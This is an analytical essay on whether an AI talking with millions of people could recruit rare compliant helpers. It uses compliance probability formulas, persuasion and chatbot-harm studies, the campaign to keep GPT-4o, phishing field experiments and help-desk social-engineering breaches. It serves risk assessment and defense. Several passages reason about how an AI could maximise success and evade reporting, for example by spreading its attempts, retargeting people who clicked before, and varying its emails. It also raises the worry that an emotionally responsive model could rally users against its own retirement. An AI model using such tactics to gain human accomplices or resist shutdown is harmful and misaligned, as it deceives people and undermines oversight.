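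| An AI can find these people cheaply | Every approach risks a report | Compliance and reporting rates from the same organizations, and how quickly anyone acts on a report |
| Some of them hold positions that matter, or can reach them | The easiest people to reach are seldom well placed | The jobs and permissions of the people whom real intruders have deceived or bribed |
| Helpers need not understand the plan | One act of compliance is not continuing loyalty | How long unwitting accomplices keep helping, and what they do when they find out |
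| An AI can reinvest its gains faster than defenders react | Defenders adapt once a method shows | Whether groups that steal large sums go on to gain lasting control, and how long each method keeps working |

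## How rare compliance adds up across millions of conversations

If an AI talks with millions of people, many could comply with its requests even if nearly everyone refused. Most objections to relying on a few compliant people concern a separate question, which is what those people could do for the AI.

### Two formulas

Suppose an AI makes the same request of *n* people, and each has the same probability *p* of complying. On average, the number who comply is

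expected compliers = *np*

If one person in 100,000 would comply and the AI has 100 million conversations, each with a different person, it can expect 1,000 compliers.

Expecting one complier is not the same as being sure of one. Someone who rolls a die six times gets one six on average, but about a third of the time gets none. To find the chance of at least one complier, it is easiest to start with the chance of none. Each person refuses with probability 1 − *p*. If they decide independently, all *n* refuse with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so

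chance of at least one complier = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If one person in a billion would comply and an AI asks a billion people, the expected number who comply is one, and the chance that at least one does is about 63 percent. If each of *n* people complies independently with probability *p*, the chance that nobody complies is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. When *p* is small, this is very close to e^(−*np*), where e is about 2.718. The chance that at least one person complies therefore depends almost entirely on *np*, so doubling the number of people asked helps an AI as much as doubling the share who comply.

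| Expected compliers (*np*) | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1% |
| 0.1 | 10% |
| 1 | 63% |
| 3 | 95% |
| 10 | 99.995% |

The formulas don't give a value for *p*, which depends on the request. It is far higher than one in 100,000 for clicking on a phishing email, but it might be zero for helping to release a deadly virus, in which case a billion requests would all fail.

### What a small experiment cannot exclude

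Researchers can measure *p* only by making requests, and they can't make very many. Suppose 300 volunteers all refuse a demanding request. If the true compliance rate were 1 percent, that would still happen about 5 percent of the time. At the usual 95 percent confidence level, the experiment rules out rates above about 1 percent but can't rule out any lower rate.

Statisticians call the general version the rule of three. If nobody complies in *n* trials, the upper limit on *p* is about 3/*n*. This limit is the value of *p* at which *n* refusals in a row would happen 5 percent of the time. The probability of that run is about e^(−*np*), and setting it equal to 0.05 gives an *np* of almost exactly 3.

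A few hundred volunteers refusing doesn't prove that nobody would comply. A compliance rate just under 1 percent would still mean nearly 10,000 compliers in a million people. To rule out a rate of one in 100,000, researchers would need to ask 300,000 people and have all of them refuse. To rule out one in a billion, they would need to ask 3 billion, more than a third of everyone alive.

But 3/*n* is only an upper limit, and the true rate may be zero. Anyone who treated it as an estimate could make any danger look large by running a very small study. The rule also applies only if the volunteers resemble the people an AI would approach and the request is the same. People who know a university is running the study may agree to things they would never do for a stranger, because they trust the university not to let anything terrible happen.

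### What the simple sum leaves out

The figure of 1,000 compliers is based on 100 million conversations with 100 million different people, but one person can have many conversations. If each person had ten conversations, and those who refused once went on refusing, the AI would have reached only 10 million people and could expect 100 compliers.

Most compliers would also be of little use. If one person in 1,000 has the access that a plan requires, the original 1,000 compliers would include one such person on average, with a 63 percent chance of including at least one. If people with that access are only a third as likely to comply as everyone else, that chance falls to 28 percent. The AI would also have to work out which of the 1,000 had the access.

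The formula for at least one complier assumes that people decide independently, and often they don't. Colleagues sit through the same training and use computers with the same restrictions. Suppose that in half of all companies nobody can comply, perhaps because their computers block unapproved programs, while in the other half 2 percent of the staff would. The average rate is 1 percent. If an AI approaches 1,000 people, the formula gives a chance of about one in 23,000 that none will comply. But if all 1,000 work for the same company, the real chance is about one in two, because the AI may have picked a company where nobody can comply. The expected number of compliers is still ten, which is the average of twenty in one kind of company and none in the other.

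An AI could get around this by spreading out its attempts. If it approached 100 people in each of ten companies, its chance of at least one success would be 99.7 percent. But spreading out would not help against a change that affects everyone at once, such as an update to the chatbot that all the conversations run through.

Uncertainty about *p* works the same way. Suppose someone is 90 percent sure that nobody would help an AI with some terrible act, and thinks there is a 10 percent chance that one person in a million would. Among a billion people, they should expect a 10 percent chance of about 1,000 helpers and a 90 percent chance of none. Averaging the two rates gives one in ten million, or 100 helpers, which wrongly makes at least one helper look nearly certain. A large population makes at least one helper nearly certain when the rate is known to be small but above zero, but it doesn't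 resolve doubt about what the rate is.

The chance of at least one complier is never greater than *np*, the expected number of compliers, no matter how people's decisions are related. If an AI can expect only 0.01 compliers, its chance of getting any is at most 1 percent.

### Averages and extremes

Studies of persuasion usually report an average effect, but very different patterns can produce the same average. A message that moves average opinion by two points on a 100-point scale may have moved everyone by two points, or it may have moved one person in fifty from one end of the scale to the other and left the rest unchanged.

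Whether a persuader needs many people who comply a little or a few who comply a lot depends on its goal. A campaign that wins over 1 percent of ten million voters gains 100,000 votes, enough to decide many elections, though perhaps none of those voters would rent it a warehouse under a false name. A hundred people who would do almost anything are too few to swing that election, but they would be very useful to a spy agency.

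The 2026 experiments in which AI beat champion debaters are mostly about the first kind of effect. Hackenburg and colleagues analysed 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people across four experiments. In three of them, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, had a text conversation with an AI or a human without being told which, and rated it again. The AI's average effect was 8.2 points larger than that of ordinary people recruited online, 5.6 larger than that of the best performers in a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants, 4.6 larger than the debaters' and 5.9 larger than professional canvassers'. In the experiments with laypeople and debaters, no individual human had a higher estimated effect than the AI's average.

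The averages include some large changes. Among people who began by opposing the proposal, 48 percent supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent after talking to a human, depending on the kind of human. People were also bad at noticing falsehoods. Whether they felt that their partner had lied had almost nothing to do with how much of what they heard was inaccurate. Targets can't report lies they don't notice, so anyone who counts on them to report a deceptive AI should be worried.

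Even so, a study of this size can't detect very rare reactions. The 95 percent interval for AI's lead over the debaters ran from 3.1 to 6.1 points. If one person in 10,000 moved by the full 100 points and nobody else moved, the average would shift by a hundredth of a point. If such people were a hundred times as common, the average would shift by one point, which is still less than the 1.5-point margin of error.

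The fourth experiment measured what people did by letting each participant give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after the conversation. Compared with people who had chatted about something unrelated, those who talked to a canvasser gave 6.6 pence more on average and those who talked to the AI gave 21.3 pence more. That difference of 14.7 pence is the basis for the finding that AI was more than three times as effective. But the share of people who gave anything was only 6 percentage points higher with the AI than with the canvassers, and much of the extra money came from larger donations. In the terms used here, the AI raised leverage as well as the compliance rate.

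About four and a half months later, the researchers offered the same people another £1 and detected no effect of either the AI or the canvassers on donations. This would hardly matter to a thief who needs only one transfer, though it would to a charity that wants regular donors.

The participants had volunteered for paid surveys, and nobody asked them to do anything dangerous or illegal. Because such requests were never tested, the rule of three gives no upper limit on how often people would comply with them.

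Hackenburg and colleagues note that the number of people who see a message tends to vary far more than its persuasiveness, so reach can matter more for mass persuasion. The same is true of rare compliance, because *n* can grow a thousandfold while *p* perhaps doubles. A chatbot that people already visit every day therefore has a great advantage over one that must find its own audience and get past spam filters and identity checks.

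### Signs of strong effects among chatbot users

Companies that run chatbots can look for rare reactions among more people than any laboratory could recruit. OpenAI estimated in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) that 0.07 percent of ChatGPT's users in a given week showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and that 0.15 percent showed possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to the chatbot, such as putting it before real relationships or obligations. The two groups overlap, so adding the percentages would count some users twice.

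The rival company Anthropic took part in a study of its chatbot, Claude. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used AI models to classify 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025, without people reading them. They looked for conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, for instance because Claude had confirmed a delusion about a government plot, and for signs that the harm had happened. Some users had acted on a conspiracy theory that Claude endorsed. Others had sent a message Claude wrote for them and regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me".

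The table applies OpenAI's shares to the 1.2 billion weekly users the company claimed in September 2026 (*DevDay 2026 Recap*, 2026). It applies Claude's shares to 100 million conversations a day, a figure Sharma and colleagues assume for a large chatbot.

| Sign | Measured share | Scaled up |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania (OpenAI) | 0.07% of weekly users | 840,000 people a week |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment (OpenAI) | 0.15% of weekly users | 1.8 million people a week |
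| Severe potential to distort beliefs (Sharma and colleagues) | 0.076% of conversations | 76,000 conversations a day |
| Evidence that a user's beliefs had become distorted (Sharma and colleagues) | 0.048% of conversations | 48,000 conversations a day |
| Evidence that a user had acted against their own values (Sharma and colleagues) | 0.018% of conversations | 18,000 conversations a day |

These numbers are large, but they don't measure how many people would obey an AI. Some of those 840,000 people would have had psychosis or mania even if they had never used a chatbot. OpenAI's page includes a sample conversation with a user who thinks that passing aircraft are stealing their thoughts. Someone in that state may be easy to frighten, but it would be hard to get them to follow a plan.

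The psychosis figure may also include many healthy people. OpenAI compares detecting these users to testing for a rare disease, where even a very accurate test can flag more healthy people than sick ones. If a detector wrongly flagged one healthy user in 2,000, those errors would account for about 600,000 of the 840,000.

In the Claude conversations, the AI followed the user more often than it led. Users' beliefs became distorted most often because Claude agreed too readily with something they already thought, and they usually sought that agreement and built on it. Some people had Claude write their romantic messages and tell them how many hours to wait before replying. They did what it said, sometimes over more than a hundred exchanges, but the romantic goals were their own. An AI that wanted them to pursue its goals would at some point have to direct them toward something else, and nobody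 has measured how many would still do as it said.

Authority projection, as the study calls it, is closer to obedience. Some users addressed Claude as "Master" or "owner", asked permission for everyday decisions, and said it knew better than they did. A few may have been role-playing. Signs of severe vulnerability appeared in about one conversation in 300. Extreme authority projection was much rarer but still appeared in more than one in 10,000. Among conversations with the potential to do harm, attachment and this kind of deference were associated with the largest increases in the chance that harm had occurred.

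In the same study, conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for harm about 8 percent of the time. The figure was below 1 percent for software development, which made up about 40 percent of all use. Engineers may be the people an AI most needs, but the low rate for software doesn't show that they are at low risk, because the figures describe topics and engineers can also ask about their relationships.

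Users rated the potentially harmful conversations more favorably than average. People who enjoy being misled are unlikely to complain, so those most affected may very rarely report it.

Sharma and colleagues found no case in which a user had demonstrably adopted a moral judgement at odds with their own values. With 1.5 million conversations, the rule of three would put the upper limit on the rate of such cases at one in 500,000. But the rule only holds if the researchers would recognise any case that occurred, and they warn that people may regret an action without returning to the chat to say so. The true upper limit is therefore higher, and the other rates of actual harm are probably underestimates for the same reason.

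These rates may not hold for later models and users. OpenAI had just updated ChatGPT when it published its estimates, and reported that the update cut unsatisfactory replies in sensitive conversations by 65 to 80 percent. Better replies might reduce attachment, though they can't stop people from having psychotic illnesses. Eight months later, OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) described a more international and diverse group of users who used ChatGPT more often and for more kinds of tasks. More frequent use could raise the rates. Among Claude conversations that users had chosen to rate, moderate or severe potential for harm became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, but Sharma and colleagues can't tell whether the models, the users or the kind of person who leaves ratings had changed. OpenAI says its estimates may change materially and later ones may not be comparable.

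### The campaign to keep GPT-4o

The users who demanded the return of GPT-4o showed signs of attachment and also acted together. OpenAI removed the model from ChatGPT on August 7, 2025, when it introduced GPT-5. Users protested under the hashtag #keep4o, and OpenAI restored the model within days. In January 2026 it announced that it would retire the model permanently, and it did so on February 13.

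In *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, Wu (2026) collected 61,846 original posts with the hashtag from August 2025 to March 2026. They came from only 6,270 accounts, an average of nearly ten posts each. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users in late 2025, or about 130,000 for every account that posted. Many supporters never posted on X, so their true share of users must have been higher. Still, the posts from this small group got more than 58 million views.

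Some of the people who wanted to keep the model had reasons other than emotional attachment. Among the posts that gave a reason, 37 percent mentioned trust or an emotional bond, 29 percent users' rights, and 28 percent the lack of an equal replacement, and many gave two reasons. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) studied 1,482 English posts from the first nine days and found signs of attachment in about 27 percent. About 13 percent, with some overlap, showed that people depended on the model for practical purposes such as work. A business owner who has spent months fitting a tool into her routine has a good reason to object when it disappears, even if nobody has manipulated her.

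*Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) reports one researcher's warning that a model built to respond to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its retirement. This is a reasonable worry, because switching off a model is one of the main ways a company can correct a mistake. But complaining online carries little risk. The people who complained also selected themselves, as fraud victims often do by answering a message, and few of them are likely to have had any access to OpenAI's systems.

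They could embarrass a company that wanted to keep its customers. In August 2025 that was enough, probably because OpenAI could offer an old model alongside the new one at little cost. Posting peaked around the old model's final retirement in February 2026, but OpenAI still went ahead.

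## How often someone in a large organization falls for phishing

Phishing is one of the few harmful requests for which researchers can measure compliance on a large scale, because many organizations send fake phishing emails to their own staff and count who falls for them. The employees are reading their ordinary work email and don't know which messages are tests.

### Two long field studies

In *Phishing in Organizations* (2021), Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun of ETH Zurich report on a study that followed 14,733 employees of one company for 15 months from July 2019. The company works in logistics, finance, transport and IT, and it picked the participants at random, so they ranged from accountants to shop staff. Each person received eight fake emails at random times. Some asked for a password and others had an attachment, such as a parcel delivery note. The researchers counted clicks and "dangerous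 actions", which meant entering a password on the fake website or switching on macros, small programs inside a document that can install malicious software.

On average, 5.67 percent of the people who received each phishing email clicked, and 4.14 percent performed a dangerous action. But over the 15 months, 32.1 percent of the staff clicked at least once and 25.4 percent performed at least one dangerous action.

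The figures were higher at UC San Diego Health, a large Californian hospital system. In 2023 it sent ten fake phishing emails to 19,789 employees, each of whom received one a month for eight months. Ho, Mirian and colleagues analysed the results in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (2025). They found that 9.7 percent of employees had clicked on at least one link by the end of the first month, and 56 percent by the end of the eighth. Hundreds of people avoided the first seven emails but clicked on a link in the eighth.

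Click rates depended heavily on the lure. Only 1.82 percent of recipients clicked on a message about resetting their Outlook password, while 30.8 percent clicked on one about changes to the vacation policy. By the formula for at least one complier, the chance of at least one click is about 84 percent if the password email goes to a hundred people or the vacation email goes to five.

One employee in the ETH study fell for six of the eight emails, and one at the hospital clicked on every email. But the hospital's results suggest that clicks were only somewhat concentrated in the same people. The average email there got clicks from about 12.7 percent of recipients, and 56 percent clicked at least once. If everyone had been equally likely to click each time, about 64 percent would have clicked at least once.

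A third set of records supports this. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues, 2026) analyses 192,840 fake phishing emails that an American university sent to 19,341 staff between 2016 and 2020. People who had clicked on one email clicked on the next 20 percent of the time, compared with 9 percent for people who hadn't. Most of that gap came from lasting differences between people. An AI that remembered who had clicked could therefore double its compliance rate by targeting them again. But since most people don't click on any given email, about three quarters of the clicks came from people who had not clicked the time before, so an employer who dismissed everyone who clicked on one test would still get most of the clicks on the next.

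### Warnings work better than lessons

The ETH researchers randomly assigned a third of the staff to see a short warning above each fake email, a third a detailed warning, and a third none. The group without warnings clicked 3,964 times, compared with 1,427 for the short warning and 1,289 for the detailed one. Since the groups were about the same size, roughly 10 percent of emails without a warning got a click. The overall figure of 5.67 percent is so low partly because two thirds of the staff saw warnings, which would appear in a real attack only if the software had already detected something suspicious.

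Training did not help. Half the staff were sent to a page of advice, which they did not have to read, whenever they performed a dangerous action. They went on to click more often than the other half, 3,593 times against 3,087. In a later questionnaire, 43 percent of those who remembered the page said it had made them feel safe, so some may have thought the company was catching dangerous emails for them.

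At the hospital, training lowered the average click rate by 1.7 percentage points, far less than the 29-point gap between the weakest and strongest lures. More than half the training sessions ended within ten seconds. People who finished an interactive lesson were about 19 percent less likely to click later, but they may have been more careful to begin with.

*Content, Nudges and Incentives* (Lain, Jost and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up by the Zurich group, suggests that the content of training matters so little because the benefit comes from reminding people that phishing exists. In the study of 4,554 employees, a simple notice warning of consequences worked at least as well as a full lesson. Rewards for reporting phishing made no difference.

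Tóth, Dubniczky and colleagues (2025) found a much larger improvement in *Sustaining Cyber Awareness*, which covered 20 European companies with about 1,300 employees in total. Anyone who fell for a fake email had to complete a short course before going back to work, and the emails' success rate halved within six months. But the companies used different lures in different months, with success rates from 0 to 36 percent, and the study describes no untrained group for comparison, so the apparent improvement could come partly from weaker lures. Dawkins and Haney (2026) still describe the value of such training as hotly debated in *Beyond the Click*.

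Organizations have not found a reliable way to teach a large staff never to click on phishing links. Sceptics of the argument about AI therefore have little support here if they rely on people learning to resist deception, but more if they rely on organizations making mistakes less harmful.

### A click is not yet a break-in

The hospital counted a click as a failure, but a click alone may not help an intruder. A person can open a fake login page, notice the strange address and close it. At the American university, recipients clicked in 12.47 percent of emails, but in the campaigns that asked for a password, only 2.99 percent of recipients submitted one. Even at the lower rate, an intruder who emailed a hundred people would have about a 95 percent chance of getting at least one password.

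These figures may still be too high. The ETH study did not check whether the passwords were real, so some employees may have typed nonsense to see what happened. The hospital also set its email filter to let the fake messages through, whereas a real attacker has to get past it.

A stolen password is much less useful if the organization requires a hardware key, a small physical device that people use when they log in. A well-designed key responds only to the genuine website, so an intruder with the password still can't get in. A password manager also helps because it fills in a password only on the website where the person saved it, but an employee can still copy the password into a look-alike site by hand.

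Ho and colleagues think such tools are likely to be a better investment than training, though they protect against only some kinds of phishing and can be awkward to use. They would not have stopped the Binance engineer from running a malicious program, and an intruder may be able to get a replacement key by phoning the help desk. But where the tools do work, an intruder can't get in with a stolen password, no matter how many employees give theirs away.

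Organizations can also limit what each account can reach. A receptionist who can't open the payroll system can't give an intruder access to it, however convincing the phishing email is. The Berlin research institute BIFOLD advises organizations to assume that personalized phishing will eventually compromise some accounts and to limit the damage.

### The race between clickers and reporters

A large staff also includes people who report phishing. Employees in the ETH study could report a suspicious email by pressing a button, and they reported 11,035 of the 117,864 fake emails, or about 9 percent. The reporting rate stayed steady over the 15 months. About a tenth of the reports came within five minutes of the email, and 30 to 40 percent within half an hour.

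Lain and colleagues estimate that if a real attack reached a hundred employees, 8 to 25 would report it, one of them probably within five minutes. If each report independently has a one in ten chance of arriving that quickly, the chance of at least one in five minutes is 57 percent with 8 reports and 93 percent with 25. The estimate of 8 to 25 reports may be slightly optimistic, because the individual fake emails got about 6 to 17 reports per hundred recipients.

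A general formula covers the earlier example of an AI that approaches people one at a time until someone complies or reports it. Let *c* be the compliance rate and *r* the reporting rate. The chance that the first person complies is *c*. If the chance of being ignored is *i* = 1 − *c* − *r*, the chance that the first person ignores the message and the second complies is *ic*, and so on. Adding up all the possibilities gives

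chance that a complier comes first = *c* + *ic* + *i*²*c* + … = *c*/(*c* + *r*)

The table applies this to three of the hospital's lures, using the low and high ends of the ETH estimate for reporting.

| Lure | Click rate | At least one click among 100 people | Click comes first if 8% report | Click comes first if 25% report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outlook password reset | 1.82% | 84% | 19% | 7% |
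| Document to sign | 9.63% | Over 99.9% | 55% | 28% |
| Vacation policy | 30.8% | Over 99.9% | 79% | 55% |

An attacker using the password email will probably get a click if they can send a hundred messages, but probably not if they must stop at the first report. With a good lure, having to stop at the first report mostly ceases to be an obstacle. A good lure may also make people less likely to report the message, in which case the attacker's chances are better than the last row shows.

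The click rates and reporting rates in the table come from two different organizations, since the hospital trial did not study reporting. Results based on rates from the same workplace are less extreme. The average rates in the ETH study imply a 38 percent chance that a click comes before a report, or 31 percent for a dangerous action. At the American university, recipients reported only 5.62 percent of emails, so the chance is 69 percent for a click but about 35 percent for entering a password. These figures are approximate because some people click and then report. In the ETH study, 6 percent of those who performed a dangerous action and saw no training page reported the email immediately.

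In *Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work*, Rozema and Davis (2025) studied 12,511 employees of an American financial technology firm. The employees clicked on 7 percent of the lures that were easy to spot and 15 percent of the hard ones. Someone reported the lure before anyone clicked on it in 36 to 55 percent of campaigns, and training did not significantly improve the odds that a report came first.

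If an attacker sends the Outlook email to a hundred people at once, the chance of at least one click is 84 percent. If the security team deletes it from every inbox after half of the people who would have clicked have done so, the chance falls only to 60 percent. To bring the chance below 10 percent, the team would have to delete the email before about one in seventeen of the people who would have clicked had done so.

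Delay also helps an attacker who approaches people one at a time. With a compliance rate of 1.82 percent and a reporting rate of 8 percent, the attacker's chance of success is 19 percent if the first report stops the attack immediately. It rises to about 67 percent if the attacker can approach another 50 people before anyone acts on the report. A late report is still useful because the security team can limit the damage after a click, for instance by resetting the person's password.

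A report of one phishing email can help find others from the same campaign. During the last five months of the ETH study, employees reported 918 real phishing emails. The researchers searched for similar messages and traced the reported emails to 252 large campaigns totaling 28,830 emails. The reports didn't overwhelm the IT department, because software checked most of them and left only about one and a half a day for people to check.

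Reporting rates also varied with the kind of work employees did. Employees who used computers for a wide range of office work reported 22 percent of the fake emails they received. Those who mostly used one specialized program, such as shop staff at a till, reported 7.6 percent and were the most likely to fall for them. An attacker who needs someone in the IT department therefore has to approach some of the people most likely to report the attempt, while one who can start with any employee can target shop staff.

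### When AI writes the emails

The field studies used human-written messages meant for a broad audience. Spear phishing, which tailors a message to one person, usually works better but takes more effort, and AI can do much of that work.

In an early test in 2024, researchers sent emails to 101 volunteers. The first report, *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024), describes a tool that searched for information about each person and then wrote and sent an email. The journal version, *Evaluating Large Language Models’ Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026), gives click rates of 54 percent for the AI, 54 percent for human experts, 56 percent for AI with human help and 12 percent for a control group. Each group had only about 25 people, so the test could not have detected a modest difference between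 the AI and the experts.

A much larger experiment found that AI helped but did worse than a person. In *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026) sent one fake email to each of 7,741 employees of a German university. When they found public information about an employee, AI models summarized it and usually wrote that person a tailored email. Other employees received a generic email written by a person or an AI. For comparison, a senior security researcher wrote 100 personalized emails by hand, spending five minutes researching and two minutes writing each one.

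| Kind of email | Emails sent | Click rate |
|---|---|---|
| Personalized, written by AI | 3,310 | 10.0% |
| Personalized, written by a person | 100 | 24.2% |
| Generic, written by AI | 2,165 | 3.7% |
| Generic, written by a person | 2,166 | 4.1% |

The AI's personalized emails got more than twice as many clicks as the generic ones, but personalization may not explain the whole difference. Everyone who received a personalized email had public information online, unlike most people who received a generic one. In the smaller comparison groups who did have such information, generic emails got click rates of 3.3 to 7.6 percent. Personalization probably still helped, though by less than the overall difference in clicks.

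The more important difference is cost. The AI's emails cost about three cents each, so 330 clicks cost roughly $100, or 30 cents a click. The human expert's emails worked better, but each click took nearly half an hour of skilled work. An AI that wants as many footholds as possible would do better to send thousands of fairly good emails, but one that needs to fool a particular administrator would have more reason to put extra effort into a single message.

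The AI's click rate was probably lower because the university had warned its staff that a phishing exercise was coming, and because the researchers used small models that they could run on their own computers. In a small trial, ChatGPT wrote better profiles of the targets. Czybik and colleagues treat the human expert's 24.2 percent as an upper bound on what better models might achieve. That bound seems too low, since the expert spent only seven minutes on each person, and a better model could do far more research at little expense.

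People with the most public information about them clicked on the AI's personalized emails about half as often as others, perhaps because the models paraphrased detailed profiles into vaguer messages. Prominent people may also be more careful, which could make the best-documented targets among the harder ones to deceive.

*Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) had volunteers rate how suspicious AI-written messages looked compared with real phishing emails, because testing the messages on their intended targets raised serious ethical concerns. Such ratings can show whether a message is believable, but not how often busy people at work would comply with it.

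The German experiment did not measure reporting, so it can't show whether AI makes an attacker more likely to get a click before someone reports the email. If 8 percent of staff reported each kind of email, that chance would rise from 32 percent for the AI's generic message to 56 percent for its personalized ones. It could rise further if people found the personalized messages less suspicious and reported them less often.

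Personalized emails may also make each report less useful. The ETH researchers could trace whole campaigns from a few reports because the messages resembled one another, but an AI can write a different email to every employee. In Czybik and colleagues' test, the university's commercial filter flagged one of 3,949 emails. The emails shared sender names, which the security team could have blocked once somebody noticed the pattern. An attacker who also varied the senders would be harder to stop, but would need more accounts and web domains, which are more expensive to replace than the text of an email.

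## What one deceived or bribed support worker has given intruders

A hardware key protects a login well, but when an employee loses one, someone has to restore their access. In a large organization this is usually the help desk's job. The people it helps can't prove who they are in the usual way, because they have lost the password, phone or key that would prove it. An impostor can therefore get in by convincing help-desk staff that they are talking to a locked-out employee, without defeating the login system.

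Telling staff to be suspicious doesn't solve the problem. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one caller in 1,000 is an impostor, and that a careful agent suspects 90 percent of impostors and 5 percent of genuine callers. In 100,000 calls, the agent would suspect 90 impostors and about 5,000 real colleagues, so about 98 percent of the suspected callers would be genuine. An agent who turned them all away would lock out thousands of people with work to do, and some would complain to the agent's boss. Agents therefore learn to let doubtful callers through.

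Many companies also give this work to contractors who have never met the people calling. A support worker who can reset anyone's login briefly has the same power as the login's owner. The outlet BTW Media, in its account of the attack on the casino company MGM Resorts, suggests that the process for restoring access may itself have been a privileged security function, even if few people thought of it as one.

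### Twitter, July 2020

On the afternoon of July 14, 2020, a group of young hackers began phoning Twitter employees, claiming to be from the company's IT department. SecurityWeek's *Twitter Hack*, which summarizes the official investigation, says that some employees reported the calls to Twitter's fraud monitoring team, but at least one believed the callers. Cooley (2020), in *Superintendent Linda Lacewell Announces Release*, says that four employees gave up their login details.

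Twitter's *An update on our security incident* (2020) explains that the intruders first used the logins of employees who didn't have permission to open the tools the hackers wanted. Those logins let them learn how the company worked, and they then targeted colleagues who did have permission. This weakens the objection that the people who are easiest to deceive seldom have useful access, because an intruder can use one person's login to find someone with more access. Other employees' reports reached the right team but didn't stop the attack.

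More than 1,000 Twitter employees had access to the company's internal tools, according to Chain Bulletin's *New York DFS Reveals Twitter Cybersecurity Issues*. If each had only a one in 300 chance of complying, a hacker who called them all would have had about a 96 percent chance of at least one success.

The tools let support staff change an account's email address and login details. The hackers targeted 130 accounts, tweeted from 45 of them, opened the private messages of up to 36 and downloaded the stored data of 7. They tweeted as Apple, Elon Musk, Bill Gates and Joe Biden, who was then running for president, and also took over Barack Obama's account. *DOJ Announces That Suspects in Celebrity Twitter Hack Have Been Charged* (Nelson, 2020) also lists Benjamin Netanyahu, then prime minister of Israel, but SecurityWeek and Cooley don't. Twitter found that the hackers had opened the inbox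 of one elected official, in the Netherlands, but found no sign that they had opened any other politician's.

The intruders used their access to sell usernames and run a scam. They started with short, old usernames, which collectors will pay for, and posted screenshots of an internal tool to show off their access. One buyer, Joseph O'Connor, agreed to pay $10,000 for a single account, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.K. Citizen Sentenced To Five Years In Prison For Cybercrime Offenses*. The intruders then tweeted from the famous accounts, promising to double any bitcoin people sent them.

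The tweets reached millions of people and brought in about $118,000. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Individuals Charged For Alleged Roles In Twitter Hack* counts more than 400 transfers, an average of less than $300 each. Many more people tried to pay, but the companies handling their money blocked the transfers. Chain Bulletin reports that the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase blocked about 5,670 transfers worth $1.3 million, and the payment company Square blocked another 358 worth about $51,000. These two companies alone stopped more than ten times as much money as the hackers received.

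When Twitter noticed the attack on July 15, it cut many of its staff off from internal systems and stopped many accounts from tweeting, including some the hackers had not taken. Many could tweet again that night, and within two more days the company had unlocked most of the accounts it had locked. Police arrested Graham Clark, the 17-year-old who led the attack, on July 31. According to the Tampa Free Press's *Bitcoin ‘Twitter Hacker’ Graham Clark Reaches Plea Deal With Prosecutors*, he received a three-year sentence, and the authorities seized all 12.86 bitcoin from the scam. O'Connor got five years in 2023, though that sentence also covered stalking and the theft of $794,000 in cryptocurrency.

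The New York State Department of Financial Services, which regulates some of the cryptocurrency companies whose accounts the hackers took, published the results of its investigation in October 2020. It found no evidence that any employee had knowingly helped. It blamed Twitter's inadequate monitoring and weak control over who could use its tools, and noted that the company had no chief information security officer. It called the hackers "unsophisticated cyber crooks" and warned, weeks before a presidential election, that the ease of the attack showed how vulnerable Twitter was to an attempt to interfere with the vote.

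The department wanted a new council to designate the largest platforms as systemically important, as the United States does with its biggest financial institutions, and an expert regulator to stress-test them. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell, in *New York DFS Calls for Regulation of Social Media Platforms* (2020), observed that this would probably need legislation and that the department could be expected to seek a role. The prospect of a role gave the department some reason to stress the danger, but its motives don't change the facts about Twitter's controls.

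### MGM Resorts and Caesars

In September 2023, an attack disrupted MGM's hotels and casinos across the United States. The Star's *MGM Resorts hackers broke in after tricking IT service desk* (2023) cites a security executive familiar with the investigation, who said the attack began when the intruders deceived the company's IT help desk. The login company Okta had warned in August of similar attacks on its customers, in which hackers got in by simple deception and then used more advanced methods to impersonate other users.

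A more dramatic version, in which a ten-minute phone call defeated a company worth $33.9 billion, has much weaker support. It came from a social media post in which vx-underground, a group that collects malicious software, credited the attack to ALPHV, a ransomware gang (ransomware locks a victim's files until the victim pays). DataBreaches (2023) doubts that anyone from ALPHV was the source, because the gang later said it had not talked to anyone about the attack before September 14. BTW Media notes that MGM's filings neither confirm the call nor explain how the intruders first got in.

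MGM Resorts (2023) told investors that it had shut down its systems after detecting the intruders, to protect customer information, and that this had disrupted some of its properties. Despite the shutdown, the intruders copied personal details of some people who had been customers before March 2019, including a limited number of Social Security and passport numbers. MGM expected the disruption to reduce a standard measure of its operating earnings by about $100 million, and it spent almost $10 million more on consultants, lawyers and other advisers. It believed its insurance would cover both the lost earnings and these fees.

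S&P Global (2023) calculated that the $100 million was about 10 percent of what MGM had earned by a similar measure in the same quarter of 2022. According to CoStar's *MGM Resorts achieves regional rate revenue records despite cyberattack setback*, the company's Las Vegas hotels were 95 percent full again by October, and it made a net profit of $161 million for the quarter of the attack. The disruption was severe for guests and staff, but it brought the intruders no closer to running a casino. MGM caused some of the disruption itself by shutting down systems, which was probably sensible because leaving them on could have exposed customers' bank and card details.

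A few weeks earlier, intruders had attacked Caesars Entertainment, another Las Vegas casino company. Caesars reported in its *Form 8-K* (2023) that the intruders had deceived its outside IT support firm. Caesars' casinos and gambling apps kept running, but the intruders copied its loyalty program database, which held driver's license or Social Security numbers for many members.

Detecting intruders early can do little to stop them. According to the notice that the Maine Attorney General published, the intruders entered Caesars' network on August 18 and began copying data around August 23. The copying began about four days after Caesars noticed suspicious activity on August 19, a date its lawyer gave the state of Maryland in Kim (2023), *Notice of Data Security Incident*.

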